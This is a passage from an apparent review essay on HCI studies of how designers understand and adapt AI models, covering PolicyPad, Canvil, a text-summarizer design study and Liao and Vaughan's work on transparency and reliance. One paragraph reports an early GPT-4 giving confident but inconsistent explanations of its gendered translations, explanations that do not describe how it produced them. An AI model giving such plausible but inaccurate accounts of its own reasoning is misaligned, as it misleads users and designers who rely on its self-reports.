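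PolicyPad therefore seems to have helped groups come up with more new rules, though not rules that other experts thought were better. The judgment of novelty is fairly uncertain. A language model screened the rules first, and then two members of the research team made the final decisions. Their initial agreement was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The 132 rules also came from just eight groups, so they are not independent pieces of evidence.

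Another problem is that PolicyPad did some of the writing. When a group edited one of the model's responses, a second model suggested a matching rule, and the participants accepted every suggestion. The simpler version had no such feature, so some of the extra novelty may have come from the second model. Five of the ten mental health experts had also helped design the tool in the earlier workshops.

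The PolicyPad study shows that a fair comparison can fit into a 90-minute session. A similar test of Canvil might have designers use the full form when designing for one group of users and a single text box for another. PolicyPad's results can't replace that test, because the experts had the part it shares with Canvil in both conditions. That part is a text that people can edit together, with a model beside it that follows the text.

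## How Canvil extends Liao's work on transparency for designers

The designers who tried Canvil could change a model, but they learned about it only from its responses. An earlier study, co-written by two of Canvil's creators, Liao and Vaughan, gave designers plenty of information about a model but no way to change it. That study, *Designerly Understanding* (Liao, Subramonyam et al., 2023), examined what designers need to know about an AI model before they can decide whether and how to use it. It defines "designerly understanding" as knowing a model well enough to use it as a design material for solving users' problems, which does not require being able to train one.

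### A design task with a text summarizer

Liao and colleagues interviewed 23 people for about an hour each. Most were designers, but three were researchers and three were product managers. Each participant spent up to 25 minutes on a design task. In the task's scenario, people on a service much like Twitter were sharing articles they had not understood, and misinformation was spreading. The company had already paid for a model that summarizes text, and the participant had to design a feature that used it to tackle the problem.

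The model was a real Microsoft product. It picks three sentences from an article and gives each one's position in the text and a relevance score from 0 to 1. Participants received an edited copy of Microsoft's model documentation, a standard written account of a model's intended uses, performance and limits. It included a warning, for example, that the model might do worse on transcribed conversations. Participants also had a spreadsheet of 20 articles with the model's output for each. Once they had a first design, they received a checklist of things to design for and a list of possible harms from the researchers.

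Seventeen of the 23 proposed showing a summary beside the shared article. Others wanted to nudge people to understand an article before sharing it, or to help them write their own summaries.

### Why the designers wanted to understand the model

Liao and colleagues identified four goals behind the participants' questions, one of which was to discard risky ideas. A designer sketched three features, including one that would interrupt people before they shared an article, and checked the examples to see how reliable the model was. If it was unreliable, the interruption would add a step for users and show them nonsense. The same designer later realized that a summary beside the article might make people read less, saying "if I saw this I would definitely not click the article."

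Nine participants varied their designs for different conditions. One applied the model only to longer articles and added a pop-up for people who shared several articles in a thread. Another decided to exclude opinion pieces, but this was a guess based on a few outputs because the documentation did not cover them. Such exceptions make a product less consistent, so their benefits have to outweigh the inconsistency. One designer accepted a poor summary of a travel article because misinformation about travel seemed less serious.

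Ten participants tried to tell end users about the model's limits. A product manager suggested a pop-up with a notice that the feature was still in preview and a link to the documentation. This would be easy to build, but users would have to work out how the documentation applied to the summary on the screen.

The remaining goal was to speak up for users within the team. A design lead imagined asking colleagues whether they had thought about a single mother using an interface that assumed she had a husband. He thought designers were well placed to present this as a human problem rather than a business one, and to reject software that actively spread misinformation.

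All four goals depend on knowing where a model fails, which the documentation often didn't fully explain. Thirteen participants wanted explanations of how the model chose its sentences, and 12 wanted to know about its training data. Six asked how well it performed on different kinds of article, and six asked for its confidence in an output, often so that they could block weak summaries. The study itself partly prompted this interest in failure, because the researchers set out to examine how designers use information about limitations and gave every participant a list of harms. We can't easily tell how many would have raised those harms unprompted.

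### Who felt they understood the model

Only five of the 23 said they understood the model well. Liao and colleagues compared the six participants with the least experience of designing for AI with the other 17:

| | Less experienced (6 people) | More experienced (17 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped looking through multiple examples | 5 (83.3%) | 2 (11.8%) |
| Felt they understood the model well | 3 (50%) | 2 (11.8%) |

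So the people who looked at the least evidence were more likely to feel that they understood the model. This result is less firm than the percentages make it look. If one of the less experienced participants had answered differently, 50% would have become 33%. If the five people who felt they understood the model had been randomly distributed among the 23, the group of six would have included three or more of them about 9% of the time. The difference in skipping examples is much harder to attribute to chance, since by the same calculation it would occur about once in 300 tries.

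Nobody tested what the participants understood, either. The evidence that the less experienced group understood less comes from their designs, which were simpler or less feasible. One designer proposed using a summary to identify and explain links with disputable content, although the model only extracts sentences and does not check them. Among the experienced participants, low confidence may even have been a sign of careful questioning, since a designer who asks more questions can be left with more unanswered. The designer who left out opinion pieces had asked what length of article suited the model and whether it quoted people as well as facts, and finished by admitting to not understanding it well.

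### From reading about a model to questioning it

The participants had little trouble following the documentation but struggled to apply it to their own product. A designer who read that the model did worse with "unstructured" articles still had to work out which users shared such articles and what might go wrong for them. Documentation writers can't foresee every product, and a designer's questions change as the design does. Liao and colleagues therefore called for tools that let designers probe a model with their own data and test their own hunches, and they thought these tools were most needed for large general-purpose models such as GPT-3.

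Few participants had such tools at work. Two had put together their own sets of test inputs and got engineers to run them, much like the designer with the character limits in the Canvil interviews. Five were excited just to see the summarizer's playground.

Canvil meets some of the needs that came out of the summarizer study:

| What designers needed | What Canvil provides |
|---|---|
| Direct access to a model | Yes, but to a general OpenAI model rather than the product's own |
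| A way to try their own examples | Yes, one input at a time |
| Model and screen design in one place | Yes, in Figma |
| A shared object for talking to engineers | Yes, a card that colleagues can edit and a prompt they can copy |
| Systematic sets of test inputs | No |
| Performance by type of input | No |
| Explanations of outputs | No |
| Confidence estimates | No |

Canvil's main strength is that it gives designers access to the model, and its main weakness is that it offers them little evidence about how the model behaves overall. Liao and colleagues warned against leaving designers to choose examples ad hoc, because this puts inexperienced designers at a disadvantage. They wanted tools to suggest varied inputs, including unusual ones, and to show how common a behavior was. In Canvil, designers still have to think of the inputs and count the failures themselves. To find out whether the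 food app served its Turkish users as well as its American ones, a designer would have to run dozens of ingredient lists for each group and tally the results.

Test sets and results broken down by type of input could be added to Canvil with fairly ordinary engineering. Explanations and confidence estimates are harder, for reasons given in Liao and Vaughan's (2023) review of the field, *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs*. A language model assigns probabilities to the words it might produce next, but these measure how likely a particular wording is. If a correct answer can be phrased in many ways, each phrasing may get a low probability, making the answer look uncertain.

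Designers could type "Why did you suggest this?" into Canvil's playground, but the answer may not describe how the model produced the suggestion. Liao and Vaughan reproduce an example in which an early version of GPT-4 translated "doctor" into Portuguese as a masculine noun and explained that the masculine is usually the default. When asked for professions where the default is feminine, it included "teacher." But in a new session it translated "teacher" as masculine and again explained that the masculine is the default. A designer who saw only one of these explanations would probably have found it convincing.

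### Does changing a model teach designers about it?

Liao and Vaughan define transparency as helping people form an appropriate understanding of what a model can and cannot do, how it works, and how to use or control its outputs. They argue that transparency and control belong together because people become frustrated when they get information about a system but cannot act on it, and they cannot control a system well if they do not understand it. The summarizer study was mostly about information, while the Canvil study dealt mostly with control.

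Feng and colleagues call adaptation and understanding "related and synergistic" and say that they focus on adaptation. That was a reasonable choice, since Liao and Vaughan had found little or no research on what people need to know about a model while adapting it. The Canvil study partly answers this question, because many of its designers could not tell how each field of the form affected the output. Liao and Vaughan describe a similar result from a study of tools that write code, where people wanted explanations mainly to help them write better prompts.

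There is some support for the further claim that designers come to understand a model by changing it. One of the few designers in the Canvil interviews who had early access to a model said that "you can identify some gaps [in capability] right off the bat." Editing a prompt also lets designers test how a model responds, which reading documentation does not. In their discussion, Feng and colleagues describe an improved "designerly understanding" among the people who used Canvil.

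The Canvil study did not measure how well designers understood the model. Its questionnaire covered usability, and the rest of the evidence is what designers wrote, drew and said. The summarizer study suggests that people can feel they understand a model after looking at very little, so such reports should be treated with caution. Canvil might reduce this problem, because designers can hardly use it without looking at outputs, or make it worse, because a few good responses to one's own prompt are very persuasive. Neither study shows which effect is larger.

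Liao and Vaughan also distinguish between the original model, the adapted model and the finished application, and suggest that people may confuse them. If a meal planner leaves the wine out of a recipe, the designer learns that the guardrail worked for that input. This doesn't show whether the original model would have left the wine out without the guardrail, or whether the finished app, with its own model and filters, will do the same.

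Feng and colleagues warn that it would be "irresponsible to assume" that designers can fully understand a model's behavior from a few rounds of tinkering. Before release, a product needs formal evaluation across the range of what users might type, and designers may need technical colleagues to help with it.

Measuring designers' understanding would not be very difficult. Liao and Vaughan suggest asking people what they think a system does and how it works, then checking how accurate and complete their answers are. In a Canvil session, designers could predict how the model would respond to ten new lists of ingredients and rate their confidence, both before and after using the widget. If their confidence rose but their predictions did not improve, the tinkering would have given them false confidence.

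### Liao's wider case for transparency

Liao is now an associate professor at the University of Michigan, where her profile at the MIDAS research institute presents transparency as a way to secure human oversight, control and appropriate trust. For trust to be appropriate, people must trust a system less when it does not deserve their trust, which is what Liao and Vaughan want. They cite repeated findings that explanations can lead people to follow an AI system even when it is wrong. A version of Canvil that explained its outputs could therefore make designers more confident without making them better informed.

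Liao has also argued that designers should have more say in how companies build AI. *UX Matters*, by Liao, Vorvoreanu and colleagues, describes a hospital where some clinicians resist an AI system that adds to their workload and others accept its treatment advice even when it is wrong. UX researchers could have used clinicians' and patients' needs to inform the choice of data and model settings, and designers could have built features that discouraged overreliance. The scenario is an illustration "inspired by true events," so it shows what designers might contribute but doesn't measure how often they succeed.

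Liao and colleagues accept that to give designers that role, companies would have to change how they work as well as what they tell designers. In the summarizer study, product managers at large companies often defined a feature before designers saw it. One designer mapped an ideal customer journey from a finished specification, then found that the technology could not support all of it.

Some of Liao's more recent work is about the people who use the finished product. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan, Liao and colleagues watched people think aloud while using ChatGPT to answer factual questions. They identified explanations, sources and inconsistencies as features of a response likely to affect how much people rely on it, then varied these features in a controlled experiment. One participant trusted ChatGPT less because it did not answer simple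 questions consistently. Designers can directly influence at least one of these features by deciding whether a response includes clickable sources.

*KnowSim* (2026), which Liao co-wrote, comes closer to providing the measurement missing from the Canvil study, though for end users rather than designers. It tests whether an AI assistant matches its explanations to what a person already knows. A simulated user starts with a map of facts, some of which depend on others, and the map changes during the conversation. The method scores how much the user learned, how well the information suited them, and whether there was too much of it. In a check against 705 real sessions, its rankings agreed with human judgments 73% to 74% of the time.

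When the researchers tested nine language models this way, the best model depended on how much the user already knew. Two of the designers in the Canvil interviews wanted their products to work for people without technical backgrounds, and an average score across all users could have led them to choose the wrong model. Canvil doesn't break results down by users' knowledge, or provide the breakdown by kind of article that participants in the summarizer study asked for. A product team would still need someone to map the facts in its own subject before it could run the test.
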